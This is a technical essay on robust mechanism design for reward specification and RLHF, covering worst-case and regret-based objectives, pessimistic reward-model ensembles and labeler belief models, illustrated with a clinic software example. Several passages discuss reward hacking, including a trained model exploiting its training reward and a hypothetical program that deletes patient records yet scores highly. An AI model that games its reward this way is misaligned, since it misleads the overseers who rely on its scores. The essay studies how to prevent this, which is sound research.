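With $\sigma = 1/2$, the buyer pays half the value. At a cost of 1 per unit, the supplier provides a quarter of a unit, and the buyer keeps a surplus of 0.5 out of a possible 1. At a cost of 0.1 per unit, the supplier provides 25 units, and the buyer keeps 5 out of a possible 10. The buyer gets half of the possible surplus whatever the unit cost.

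The guarantee falls from 1 to $1/e$, about 0.37, as $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and the buyer's demand becomes more sensitive to price. If the supplier's cost may follow any convex curve, the guarantee at $\sigma=1/2$ is about 0.41 instead of 0.5, and it falls to 0 as $\sigma$ approaches 1. A developer who allows for more kinds of reward should expect a similarly weaker guarantee. The buyer also has a natural zero, which is no trade, while the developer has none. The developer could measure gains over the reference model instead, with the drawback already described.

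### Using one's own model behind a guarantee

Most developers have some opinion about which reward is likely, even if they wouldn't rely on it entirely. In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025) give such an opinion a limited role. The designer first shortlists every rule with the best possible guarantee, then uses their own model of the situation to choose among them.

Suppose the $q$-th unit of a good is worth $10-q$ to a buyer, and the supplier's cost $c$ per unit is between 2 and 5. If the buyer considers all these costs equally likely, it maximizes its expected gain by buying $12-2c$ units. That is fewer than the efficient $10-c$, because buying less from high-cost suppliers lets the buyer pay low-cost suppliers less to reveal their costs. The buyer's expected gain is 14, but it gains only 8 if the cost is 5.

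No rule can guarantee more than 12.5. Always buying 5 units for 25 achieves this, and so do infinitely many other rules. The best of them under the buyer's own model is to buy $12-2c$ units but never fewer than 5, which gains 13.25 on average. The buyer gives up 0.75 on average to gain 4.5 in the worst case. Pavan points out in *Robust Contract Design* that many worst-case-optimal rules are dominated, meaning that some other rule is never worse and sometimes better. Always buying 5 units is one of these, so a designer who considers only the guarantee could easily pick a needlessly bad rule.

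The method doesn't help with the three policies, because only A has the best worst case, so the shortlist has one entry. Mishra and colleagues also consider a looser shortlist that admits any rule that keeps at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the best guarantee. With $\gamma=0.75$, a policy has to yield at least 3, which is the floor that led to policy B. Somebody has to choose the fraction, and a small change in it can change the result. With a floor of 3.1, the choice goes back to A.

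A guarantee can also fail abruptly if the designer is slightly wrong about what is possible. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, describe a seller who knows only that the median buyer values a good at 100. Posting a price of 100 guarantees average revenue of 50, since at least half the buyers will pay it, and no other rule guarantees as much. But if the median is really 99, with half the buyers valuing the good at 99 and the rest at 0, the seller sells nothing.

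Ball and Kattwinkel find this fragility in many published worst-case designs, and minimizing regret doesn't always prevent it. In one design, the seller knows that values lie between 0.5 and 1, and a randomized price keeps regret below 0.35. If a buyer's value is slightly below 0.5, the buyer never buys and regret jumps to about 0.5. The fragility comes from tailoring a rule to a few exact worst cases. Carroll's linear contracts don't have this problem, as long as the share isn't zero.

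As a remedy, Ball and Kattwinkel propose adding every nearby probability distribution to the set and solving the problem again. They measure nearness with, for example, the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. For a reward specification, the main thing to avoid is a sharp cutoff exactly at the edge of what the developer thinks possible.

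### Pessimistic scores from several reward models

Developers usually choose how to score each output and let training find the policy, rather than comparing a few finished policies. To allow for several possible rewards, they commonly train an ensemble of several reward models on the same task and combine the scores cautiously. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), describes three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced in 2024: take the average score, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average.

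Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula. Let $p$ be the developer's probability distribution over the reward $r$ of an output. An imaginary opponent may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ to make the average reward low, but pays $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The reward that remains is

$$\tilde r \;=\; \inf_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} \;=\; -\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

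When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing anything, and $\tilde r$ is the average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears, and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If $p$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule.

Suppose ten reward models score the clinic's two programs, tidy program A and clumsier program B. All ten give B a 4. Nine give A a 5, and one, which penalises the deletions, gives it a −3. A's average is 4.2, so averaging favours A. A scores about 3.3 with $\beta=5$, −0.7 with $\beta=1$, and −3 under the minimum. All three are below B's 4, so each of these methods favours B.

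The variance rule is a poor approximation here because the ten scores are far from normally distributed. With $\beta=0.25$, it gives A −8.6, far below the lowest score from any ensemble member. Variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble: with five members, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the penalty coefficient $\lambda$, which saves the developer from tuning another number. They acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and don't have to be equal. With $\lambda=0.1$, program A would score about −2.8, so this default can be almost as cautious as the minimum. Their paper is theoretical and reports no training runs.

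Taking the minimum separately for each output is more pessimistic than using the worst-case value in the policy table. Suppose one reward model scores two outputs 4 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 4. A policy that gives each output half the time has an expected reward of 2 under either model. The output-by-output minimum is 0 for both outputs, even though neither model scores both of them 0. Under that method, hedging between the outputs is therefore worth 0, the same as always giving one of them.

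According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2024, reached similar conclusions but found that the minimum could do worse than the average when the ensemble was too small or its members too alike. They also noted that members can share mistakes. Shared mistakes are a serious problem for program A, because if no labeler noticed the deletions, all ten reward models will probably give it a 5. An ensemble trained on the same labels mostly captures random variation in fitting. To capture the more important disagreement, which is about what the labelers believed, the developer would need to fit at least one member under each plausible belief model.

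Other methods allow for changes in the comparisons themselves. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, train against the worst distribution of preference data within a certain distance of the collected data. They report better results than earlier robust and non-robust methods on three benchmarks, including for mixtures of preferences absent from the training data. The distance measure matters for novel outputs because a set based on the Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared divergence can only reweight the collected comparisons, so it never includes a kind of comparison the developer didn't collect. A Wasserstein set can include one if it is close enough to the data.

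### Training against regret

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) train a model to minimize worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case value. They let the true average scores of all responses to a prompt differ from the learned scores by a total of at most $\delta$, the ambiguity budget.

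Suppose the learned scores are 5 for program A, 4 for program B and 1 for a third program, and $\delta=2$. Always choosing A can lead to a regret of 1, because B could really be worth 6 while A is worth 5. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret chooses A 75% of the time and B 25%. If A is really worth 7, this policy gets 6.25, and if B is really worth 6, it gets 5.25, so the regret is 0.75 in both cases. A designer who maximizes worst-case value would instead choose A and B equally often, which guarantees a value of at least 3.5 but can lead to a regret of 1.5.

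Wang and colleagues call their general solution water-filling. Sort the learned scores $\hat r_i$ from highest to lowest and find a threshold $t^*$. Each response except the best one gets probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(\hat r_i-t^*,\,0)}{\delta}$$

and the best response gets the rest. In the example, the threshold is 3.5, so B gets $(4-3.5)/2 = 0.25$. A larger budget lowers the threshold and brings in more responses.

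They also prove that if the learned scores rank all responses correctly, this policy is at least as good as the one that maximizes worst-case value. If the ranking is wrong, it can do worse. For example, if program A deletes patients and is really worth −3, the regret policy averages −1.25 and the equal split averages 0.5. A budget of 8 would be large enough to cover this error, but the regret policy would still choose A 54% of the time. The budget treats errors on any program, in either direction, as equally plausible, so it doesn't reflect any suspicion the developer has about A.

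No one can list every response a language model could give, so Wang and colleagues approximate this solution with a bonus. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, and each answer's score becomes

$$\hat r_i+\delta\,w_i,\qquad w_i\propto e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}$$

The weight $w_i$ is largest for high-scoring answers that the model rarely gives, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the bonus concentrates on a few of them. The implementation rescales the probabilities within each group because any long answer has a tiny probability. The rest of training is standard GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with the others in its group.

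They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using one reward model for training and a larger one for evaluation. The two agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives the best evaluation score each method reached during training, averaged over five runs. All scores are improvements on the initial model.

| Method | Best evaluation score | Training reward at that point | KL divergence from initial model |
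|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, with growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO (an older standard method) | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The regret method did best, but its lead over GRPO is modest and depends on details such as how the bonus is distributed. A simpler version that gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer reached only 1.17. The evaluator was a reward model rather than people, and Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model of this kind to set the initial budget and tune the method. Both ensemble methods and the worst-case method did worse than the standard methods they were meant to improve on, so a developer can't assume that a cautious method will beat a standard one.

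### How cautious to be

A cautious ensemble lowers the score of any output its members disagree about, and they often disagree about new kinds of output, so the trained model keeps to familiar answers. When the clinic asks it to keep two databases in sync, it writes another script for someone to run by hand, even if the labelers would have preferred an agent. For a similar reason, the pessimistic median discouraged programs that run unattended.

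Too large a budget makes the regret method excessively cautious. As the budget grows, the ideal policy comes closer to choosing uniformly among all possible responses, so it would produce mostly gibberish, since nearly all possible strings of text are.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result for worst-case value to excessive caution, but their figures only partly support this. The worst-case model moved about as far from the initial model as the regret model did and scored about as well on the training reward. An overly cautious model should have had a lower training reward. The worst-case model seems to have found answers that scored well on the training reward but poorly with the evaluator, which looks more like ordinary reward hacking.

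The most direct check is to train models with several budgets and ask people to compare the results. If people prefer the model with the smaller budget, the larger budget was too cautious.

To size the budget, Wang and colleagues start with a pilot. They generate answers from the initial model, score them with both the training reward model and a stronger one, and use the typical difference as the starting budget. During training, they increase the budget in proportion to the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the initial model. The justification is an inequality. If $h$ is the size of the reward model's error on an answer, then for any $k>0$,

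$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\;\le\;\frac1k\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{k h}\big]\Big)$$

The developer can measure the divergence, and Wang and colleagues treat the last term as a constant. But rare, large errors can dominate that constant. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on one answer in a million, where it is off by 20. With $k=1$, the last term is about 6.2. A pilot of a thousand answers would almost certainly contain no errors, so the developer would estimate a starting budget of zero. Training for high scores may then make the answers that the reward model scores wrongly more common.

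A pilot also needs a more accurate evaluator than the reward model. None exists for the agents that run unattended for months, and the initial model may never propose them. The developer then has to guess the range of possible values. Suppose an ordinary program is worth 5, and the agents could be worth as little as −5 or as much as 15, depending on how labelers would feel about software running unattended. Either choice risks a regret of 10. If the developer lowers the bottom of the range to −15, the program has the lower worst-case regret. If the developer instead keeps the bottom at −5 and raises the top to 25, the agents do. The choice depends entirely on the two limits the developer guessed.

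Adding more candidate rewards to the set isn't always safer. When policies are compared by their worst-case value, a single reward that makes every policy almost equally bad can hide the differences between them. But a set that is too small leaves out the reward that matters. It seems more sensible to add specific rewards that the developer can justify, with a reason such as "labelers trusted the logs", than to widen the range around one learned score until it feels large enough.

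### From the objective to the trained model

Once the developer has chosen policy B and written an objective for which B is optimal, training still has to produce a model that follows B. The water-filling solution assumes that a policy's answers to each prompt can be set independently. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing its answers to one prompt also changes its answers to others. The objective also measures behaviour only on the training prompts, and two models that do equally well on those may behave differently on other prompts.

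A model that learned in short training tasks to ask before changing a record might stop asking in the fourth month of a real deployment. Training it to minimize regret instead of maximizing worst-case value wouldn't prevent this. The developer has to test the trained model in long deployments, including ones unlike any of the training tasks.

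## Deciding how much to assume about labelers

The clinic's developer suspects that labelers trust any program that keeps a log. The developer could put this into a belief model and correct the labels for it. If labelers do trust logs, the trained model will write programs worth 10 on average, after costs. If they simply like logs, the correction will be wrong and the programs will be worth 2. The developer could instead test every program and show labelers the results before they vote. This design is detail-free because it works the same way whatever labelers believe about logs, but the programs will be worth 8 after the cost of testing.

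Let $p$ be the probability that the belief model is right. The fitted design is better if

$$10p+2(1-p) > 8$$

which means $p>0.75$. More generally, if a correct belief model gains $G$ over the detail-free design and a wrong one loses $L$, the developer should use it only when $p$ exceeds $L/(L+G)$. Here $G$ is 2 and $L$ is 6. In Carroll's auction with the side bet, the seller earns 0.58 if right about the buyers' beliefs and nothing if the buyers stay away, while a second-price auction earns 0.42. That seller should be more than 5/7, or 71%, sure.

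The developer can estimate the 8 by running the detail-free design as a pilot and having experts inspect a random sample of the resulting programs. The 10 and the 2 need simulation, because the developer can't choose what real labelers believe. The developer can create two groups of simulated labelers with known values, one that trusts logs and one that likes them, then apply the same correction to both sets of labels and train a small model on each. The results show how well the correction works when it is right and when it is wrong.

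The probability $p$ is harder to estimate. The developer could use the belief model to predict how labelers will vote on new batches of programs and count how often the predictions hold. If they hold in 17 of 20 batches, the success rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%, which includes 75%. At the same success rate, it would take about 80 batches to exclude 75%. Even then, a good record on short scripts is weak evidence about agents that run for months, so $p$ is mostly a guess for novel outputs.

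It can be worth testing whether an assumption about labelers holds before choosing a design. At $p=0.75$, both designs have an expected value of 8. A developer who learned the answer first would get 10 three-quarters of the time and 8 otherwise, or 9.5 on average, so a decisive test is worth up to 1.5.

### The case for assuming nothing

A developer who won't assign a value to $p$ can compare worst cases, and 8 is better than 2. But another rule might use labelers' beliefs and still have a good worst case. In *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, Chung and Ely (2007) asked whether a designer who knows nothing about beliefs should consider only strategyproof rules, which economists also call dominant-strategy rules.

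For example, a seller licenses software to two hospitals. Each values it at 4 or 5 with equal probability, and their values match 70% of the time. The best strategyproof rule charges each hospital 4. Even when the other hospital's value is 5, a price of 5 would lead to a sale only 70% of the time, bringing in 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 on average.

If the hospitals know about the 70%, the seller can do better with a side bet. A hospital that claims a value of 4 must also accept a bet that pays it 0.75 if the other hospital reports 4 and costs it 1.75 if the other reports 5. A hospital that really has a value of 4 breaks even on the bet. A hospital with a value of 5 that claimed 4 would lose 1 on the bet on average, which cancels what it would save by lying. The seller can therefore charge each hospital its full value and collect 4.5 on average.

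If the only change is that hospitals with a value of 4 now believe the other hospital has a 50% chance of having a value of 5, they will accept only an even-money bet, and the stake has to be 2.5 to deter a hospital with a value of 5. But the other hospital's value is actually 4 in 70% of these cases, so the seller loses an average of 1 to each hospital with a value of 4. This cancels the extra 1 from each hospital with a value of 5, and average revenue returns to 4.

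As Carroll describes the worst case in Chung and Ely's proof, a bidder with a given value holds the beliefs that would be correct for a bidder known only to have at least that value. If the distribution of values meets a regularity condition, no auction earns more than the best strategyproof one under these beliefs. Chung and Ely also give an example where the condition fails and, whatever the seller thinks the bidders believe, some auction with side bets earns strictly more than the best strategyproof one.

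The result gives a developer a reason not to rely on assumptions about what labelers expect of each other. But it still assumes that bidders have private values and that the seller knows the distribution of those values, perhaps from earlier auctions. A developer has no such distribution for a kind of output that nobody has labeled.

In *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, Tilman Börgers objected to Chung and Ely's conclusion. Yamashita and Zhu (2018) report in *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* that he constructed a rule that earns at least as much as the best strategyproof auction under all beliefs, and strictly more under some. This is compatible with Chung and Ely's theorem, because two rules can tie in the worst case and differ elsewhere.

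A voluntary bet shows how that can happen. Suppose there is a third hospital, the seller still charges everyone 4, and the first two hospitals can bet with each other at even money on whether the third will report 5. Each bettor stakes 1 and pays the seller a fee of 0.1. If one thinks the chance is 80% and the other thinks it is 40%, both expect to gain, and the seller earns 0.2. If they agree on the chance, nobody bets and the seller is no worse off. The third hospital has no reason to lie, as long as the others can't bribe it.

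Voting has a similar example, which Carroll attributes to Börgers and Smith. The default is a random dictatorship. Voters can look for a compromise, but any one of them can veto it and return to the lottery, so no voter can end up worse off than under the random dictatorship. The five labelers from earlier each have a favourite that is worthless to the others, and they share a second choice worth, say, 0.95 to everyone. The lottery gives each labeler 0.2 on average, while the compromise gives each 0.95. The $1/k$ bound doesn't apply because the rule isn't strategyproof, as whether to propose or accept a compromise can depend on what a labeler expects of the others. The rule could suit five programmers in one company, but with thousands of labelers, somebody would always veto.

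When values are interdependent, the case for assuming nothing about participants' beliefs depends on whether other people's information can change which of a participant's payoff types values the good more. Yamashita and Zhu extend Chung and Ely's result to ex post incentive compatible rules when it cannot. When it can, they show that some other rule may earn strictly more than the best ex post rule, whatever participants believe.

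Labelers can easily violate the condition. One labeler may have checked that a program handles patients with the same name but find it ugly, while another hasn't checked but likes the style. If a colleague reports that the clinic has many such patients, the program is worth more to the first labeler than to the second. If the colleague reports none, the order reverses. Yamashita and Zhu's improvement can be arbitrarily small under some beliefs, so it doesn't raise the worst-case guarantee. Still, Jehiel and colleagues found that, for this kind of information, the only ex post rules are usually constant ones, so insisting on ex post honesty gives up the most in the cases where the argument for it is weakest.

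### When the model is only slightly wrong

The break-even calculation treats a belief model as right or wrong, though most models are nearly right. In *Screening with an Approximate Type Space*, Madarász and Prat (2010) show that even a small error in the model can cause a large loss when a designer offers people a menu.

In a version of their example, a seller offers clinics a generic program and customized ones. Each clinic has a number $t$, and these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Every clinic values the generic program at 4. Clinic $t$ values a program customized for $y$, where $y$ is between 1 and 2, at $4+4(t-1)-8|y-t|$. Ideally, the seller charges 4 for the generic program and $4+4(y-1)$ for version $y$. Clinics above 1 then buy the version made for them, and the seller earns an average of 5 per clinic.

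But the seller's model assumes that $t$ comes in steps of 0.02, so the menu has a version for 1.50 and one for 1.52, but none for 1.51. A clinic at 1.51 values the 1.50 version at 5.96, which is less than its price of 6.00, so it buys the generic program instead. Every other clinic that falls between two steps does the same, and the seller's average revenue drops to 4. Finer steps don't help, because each price leaves its intended buyer exactly indifferent, so any mismatch changes what the clinic buys.

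The seller can fix this by sharing the profit. If it takes 10% off every price (its costs are zero here), the generic program sells for 3.60 and the 1.50 version for 5.40. The clinic at 1.51 now gains 0.40 from the generic program and 0.56 from the customized one, so it buys the customized one. Average revenue is about 4.5. The percentage discount works because it takes more off the price of the more profitable products. Taking the same amount off every price would leave the clinic's choice unchanged.

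To choose the share, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between a real buyer and the model's nearest buyer, and $K$ how quickly values change with that distance, scaled so that the largest possible profit is 1. With a share $\tau$, a buyer who strays from the intended product costs the seller at most $2K\varepsilon/\tau$, and the discount itself costs at most $\tau$. The sum is smallest at

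$$\tau=\sqrt{2K\varepsilon}$$

and Madarász and Prat prove that the total loss, compared with knowing the truth, is at most four times this amount. If $K\varepsilon$ is 0.0002, the seller gives back 2% and loses at most 8% of the largest possible profit. If it is 0.01, the seller gives back 14% and the bound is 57%, which isn't very reassuring. They also prove that no scheme that starts from the model's optimal menu and adjusts its prices works in general without some such sharing rule, a result that also appears in the published version, *Sellers with misspecified models* (Madarász and Prat, 2017).

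Suppose a developer offers labelers \$5 for a quick comparison or \$20 for a careful audit, based on a model in which the audit's extra effort costs labelers \$15. If the extra effort really costs \$15.10, every labeler takes the quick job. The developer can allow for this error by giving labelers 10% of its profit on each job. If a comparison is worth \$10 to the developer and an audit \$50, its profits are \$5 and \$30, so the payments rise to \$5.50 and \$23. Labelers then choose the audit as long as the extra effort costs them less than \$17.50.

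Slack of this kind can change the break-even calculation. Suppose the clinic's belief model has a 30% chance of being exactly right, a 55% chance of being nearly right and a 15% chance of being badly wrong. The fitted design averages 4.4 if it yields 10 when the model is exactly right and 2 otherwise. A version with some slack might yield 9.5 when the model is exactly or nearly right and 2 when it is badly wrong. That version averages about 8.4, which is better than the detail-free design's 8.

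### Assuming a little

Designers can also assume something about beliefs without assuming everything. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2020), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, give each payoff type a set of possible beliefs and require honesty to be best on average under every belief in the set. A set with one belief gives ordinary interim incentive compatibility, and a set with all beliefs gives the ex post kind. Their main example mixes a reference belief with anything else:

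$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{reference belief}+\varepsilon\times\text{any belief}$$

The peer-scoring example with one possible bug shows how much doubt a payment rule can tolerate. Labelers who found nothing thought there was a 2/3 chance that their colleague had also found nothing, while labelers who found the bug were certain that their colleague had found nothing. The payments favoured reporting the bug when this probability was above 5/6. With doubt $\varepsilon$, a labeler who found the bug might put the probability as low as $1-\varepsilon$, so the payments work up to $\varepsilon=1/6$.

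The developer can do better by setting the payments so that the cutoff is 3/4. A labeler who finds nothing assigns a probability of at most $2/3+\varepsilon/3$, so both types stay on the correct side of the cutoff until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/4. Beyond that, the two types' ranges of probabilities overlap. Someone who found the bug and someone who didn't could then have the same expectation about their colleague's report, and no payment based on that report can give both a strict reason to be honest. The developer can find out whether the ranges overlap by asking labelers for their forecasts in a pilot.

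Lopomo and colleagues prove that overlap can severely limit which rules are available. In many standard settings with a continuum of payoff types, a monotone rule that tolerates any doubt must be ex post incentive compatible. This holds, for example, when every payoff type has the same reference belief and the set includes every belief within some distance of it, however small. Labelers' personal tastes may fit this case. If a labeler can infer nothing about colleagues from preferring short comments, a designer with even slight doubt about labelers' beliefs cannot use those beliefs to reward honesty.

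Sometimes one fact about beliefs is enough. Lopomo and colleagues mention work by Ollár and Penta (2017, 2019) on implementation under moment conditions, which restrict features of a distribution such as its average. The shared-good model from the section on guarantees shows what an average can do. There, a labeler's best report was

$$\theta_i'=\theta_i+\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}(\theta_j-\theta_j')$$

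so each labeler corrected for the others' lies, and honesty was sure to result only if $\gamma$ was small. Now assume the developer knows that every labeler, whatever their own payoff type, expects colleagues' payoff types to average 0.5. An extra payment proportional to $\theta_i'\sum_{j\neq i}(\theta_j'-0.5)$ can replace each colleague's report in the formula with 0.5. The best report becomes

$$\theta_i'=\theta_i+\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_j]-0.5\big)=\theta_i$$

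Honesty is now each labeler's best choice whatever their colleagues report and however large $\gamma$ is, and labelers don't need twenty rounds of reasoning to reach it. If labelers actually expect an average of 0.6, then with $\gamma=0.5$ and five labelers, each overstates by 0.2. A developer with records of past labels could publish the average to give labelers a reason to believe it, but no such records exist for the first output of a new kind.

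Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2013), in *Robust virtual implementation: Toward a reinterpretation of the Wilson doctrine*, let the designer rule out some of the beliefs labelers might hold about each other's payoff types, but allow any beliefs about those beliefs. They require the right outcome only with probability close to 1. Bergemann and Morris had found this weaker requirement no easier to meet than exact implementation in an important class of settings, because labelers with different payoff types can have beliefs that make their preferences identical.

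Artemov and colleagues point out that such coincidences require an exact match. In the example with $\gamma=1/4$, labelers with types 0 and 1 both valued the good at 1, but if the type 0 labeler expects the four colleagues' types to total 3.9 instead of 4, that value falls to 0.975. These coincidences have probability zero under any smooth distribution of beliefs, and ruling them out is enough to tell payoff types apart in almost every setting with at least three outcomes. For labeling, this means the developer has to know that labelers' expectations never exactly offset what they found themselves.

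This assumes very little, but it solves only part of the problem. Honesty still has to be best under every remaining belief, which is as strict as the ex post test if the designer has ruled out only the coincidences. There is also a practical difficulty, because the theoretical difference between labelers who value the good at 1 and at 0.975 is probably smaller than the noise in anyone's labels.

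Another compromise limits how far labelers have to reason. Börgers and Li, in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, study rules under which participants need beliefs about others' preferences, but not about others' beliefs. In the earlier example, the shortlister only has to guess whether the picker is P or Q, and the picker doesn't have to guess anything. A developer who uses such a rule assumes that labelers can guess their colleagues' tastes, which is much more plausible for people doing piecework than assuming they can work through a long chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

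Data can replace the common prior if the truth comes out after each round. In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) study a designer and one agent who interact repeatedly and both see the truth each time. Instead of a prior, they assume that the agent, judged in hindsight, makes nearly the best use of its information. In each round, the designer forecasts the truth from past rounds and picks the rule whose worst case is best when the agent responds only approximately optimally. The designer then does nearly as well as under the best fixed rule, but learning is slow. One term in the bound on the designer's regret shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the agent may know more than the designer, the designer also faces a loss that more rounds don't remove. The method could suit short programs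 that the developer tests after each label, but not matters of taste, where no test reveals the truth.

### A reward menu that needs only a bound

The reward menu of Bergemann and colleagues is a detailed example of what a designer can do with a single fact about an evaluator. Suppose a model decides how much evidence to require before merging two patient records. The right amount, $\theta$, varies from job to job and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When the model takes action $a$, the developer loses $(a-\theta)^2$, the model loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, where $b$ is its bias, and an evaluator with bias $w$ loses $(a-\theta-w)^2$. The evaluator can see the model's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but can't see $\theta$.

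If the developer lets the evaluator set any reward, the evaluator will choose $-2(b-w)a$. The model then maximizes $-(a-\theta-b)^2-2(b-w)a$, which gives $a=\theta+w$. The evaluator's bias $w$ has replaced the model's bias $b$, and the developer loses $w^2$.

The menu restricts this choice. The evaluator reports a bias $\hat b$ for the model, and the developer applies the reward

$$r_{\hat b}(a)=\begin{cases}-2\hat b\,a & \text{if } 0\le a\le 1\\[2pt] (\bar a-1)^2-2\hat b\,a & \text{if } a=\bar a \text{ or } a=1-\bar a\\[2pt] -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

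Here $\bar a$ is an extreme action above 1, and $1-\bar a$ is its mirror image below 0. The term $-2\hat b a$ cancels a bias of $\hat b$, so the model behaves as if its bias were $b-\hat b$. After an honest report, the model's best action is exactly $\theta$, so it chooses $\theta$.

Suppose the evaluator understates the model's bias by $\delta$. The model then wants $\theta+\delta$. If this is at most 1, the model chooses it. If it is more than 1, the model has to choose between 1 and the extreme action, and the difference in its payoff is

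$$2(\bar a-1)(\theta+\delta-1)$$

in favour of the extreme action. This is positive, so the model takes $\bar a$ whenever $\theta$ is above $1-\delta$, which happens with probability $\delta$ (for $\delta$ up to 1). A larger lie therefore makes the extreme action more frequent.

Set $\bar a$ at 1.6 and let the evaluator's bias be 0.1. If the evaluator is honest, its loss is $0.1^2=0.01$. If it understates the model's bias by 0.1, it gets the action it wants in 90% of cases, with no loss. In the other 10%, the model takes action 1.6 when the evaluator wanted something between 1.0 and 1.1. The average squared distance in those cases is about 0.30, so the expected loss from lying is about 0.030, three times the loss from honesty.

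Small lies are the most tempting. A lie of size $\delta$ close to zero moves ordinary actions towards what the evaluator wants, a gain of about $2w\delta$. It also sends a share $\delta$ of cases to the extreme action, each costing about $(\bar a-1-w)^2-w^2$ more than honesty would. Honesty is best for every bias up to a known bound $\bar w$ if the cost is greater than the gain at the bound, which gives

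$$\bar a > 1+\bar w+\sqrt{\bar w^2+2\bar w}$$

For $\bar w=0.1$ this is $1.1+\sqrt{0.21}$, or about 1.56. At $\bar a=1.6$, a small lie brings the evaluator a gain of $0.20\delta$ and a loss of $0.24\delta$. At $\bar a=1.5$ the loss would be only $0.15\delta$, so the evaluator would lie. Overstating the model's bias works the same way in reverse, giving the model an incentive to take $1-\bar a$ when $\theta$ is low. When the evaluator is honest, the model takes an extreme action with probability zero.

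If the bound is wrong, the guarantee fails. With $\bar a=1.6$ and an evaluator bias of 0.2, the evaluator's best lie is to understate by about 0.08. The developer then loses about 0.04, roughly as much as if the evaluator had set the reward freely.

Setting $\bar a$ at 5 would cover much larger biases, but it makes honest mistakes very harmful, even though nobody expects the model to take that action. If the evaluator reads the model's bias as 0.02 lower than it is, the model takes the extreme action in 2% of cases. The developer's average loss is then about 0.008 with $\bar a=1.6$ and 0.32 with $\bar a=5$. Even with $\bar a=1.6$, a misreading of 0.05 leads to a loss of about 0.022. That is more than the roughly 0.013 the developer would lose, with the same misreading, by letting an evaluator with a bias of 0.1 choose freely.

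So the developer can do without the evaluator's exact bias, the model's bias and the right action, but has to know several other things:

- All three parties lose the squared distance from their preferred action. With other losses, the term $-2\hat b a$ would not cancel the bias exactly.
- The model finds its best action under whatever reward applies. A half-trained model may not, and could take an extreme action by accident or miss one that was meant to expose a lie.
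- The evaluator sees the model's bias exactly.
- Every part of the range is equally likely. If $\theta$ never exceeded 0.9, an evaluator could understate the bias by 0.1 without ever triggering the extreme action.
- The developer can forbid all other actions.

For most labeling projects, knowing all of this is less realistic than knowing roughly what labelers expect of each other. The menu looks more practical when one AI model supervises another on a narrow task where the developer can measure biases and safely simulate the extreme actions.

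### Which assumption to drop first

The formula $L/(L+G)$ also helps to rank assumptions. A developer should first drop an assumption that helps little when true, does a lot of harm when false and is often false. The shared prior is the first to drop, because labelers with the same opinion can easily have different expectations of their colleagues, and several payment rules don't need it. Assumptions about what labelers notice are later candidates, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means the developer has to keep some of them.

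| Order | Assumption | What to use instead | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labelers share a prior that the developer knows | A range of beliefs from a pilot, or pay for agreement on rankings | Labelers who gave the same answer make very different forecasts of colleagues' votes |
| 2 | Labelers reason many steps ahead about each other | Rules that need at most a guess about colleagues' tastes | Explaining the same payments in different words changes the labels |
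| 3 | The developer knows labelers' exact accuracy and effort costs | Bounds, with some slack in the payments | Agreement rates or choices of job differ from the forecast |
| 4 | One belief model describes what labelers notice | Two or more rival models, and expert audits | Test results change votes that the model predicted would stay the same |
| 5 | The values of features add up | New labels on unfamiliar combinations | Labelers rate a combination very differently from the sum of its parts |

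The developer should decide in advance how large a change in labeler agreement counts as meaningful. If two labelers are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they should agree on 82% of programs. With 400 programs labeled twice, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a fall to 78% is hard to dismiss as noise. The developer should take a sharp rise just as seriously, because labelers who have all started judging by the tidiness of the logs will agree more than before.

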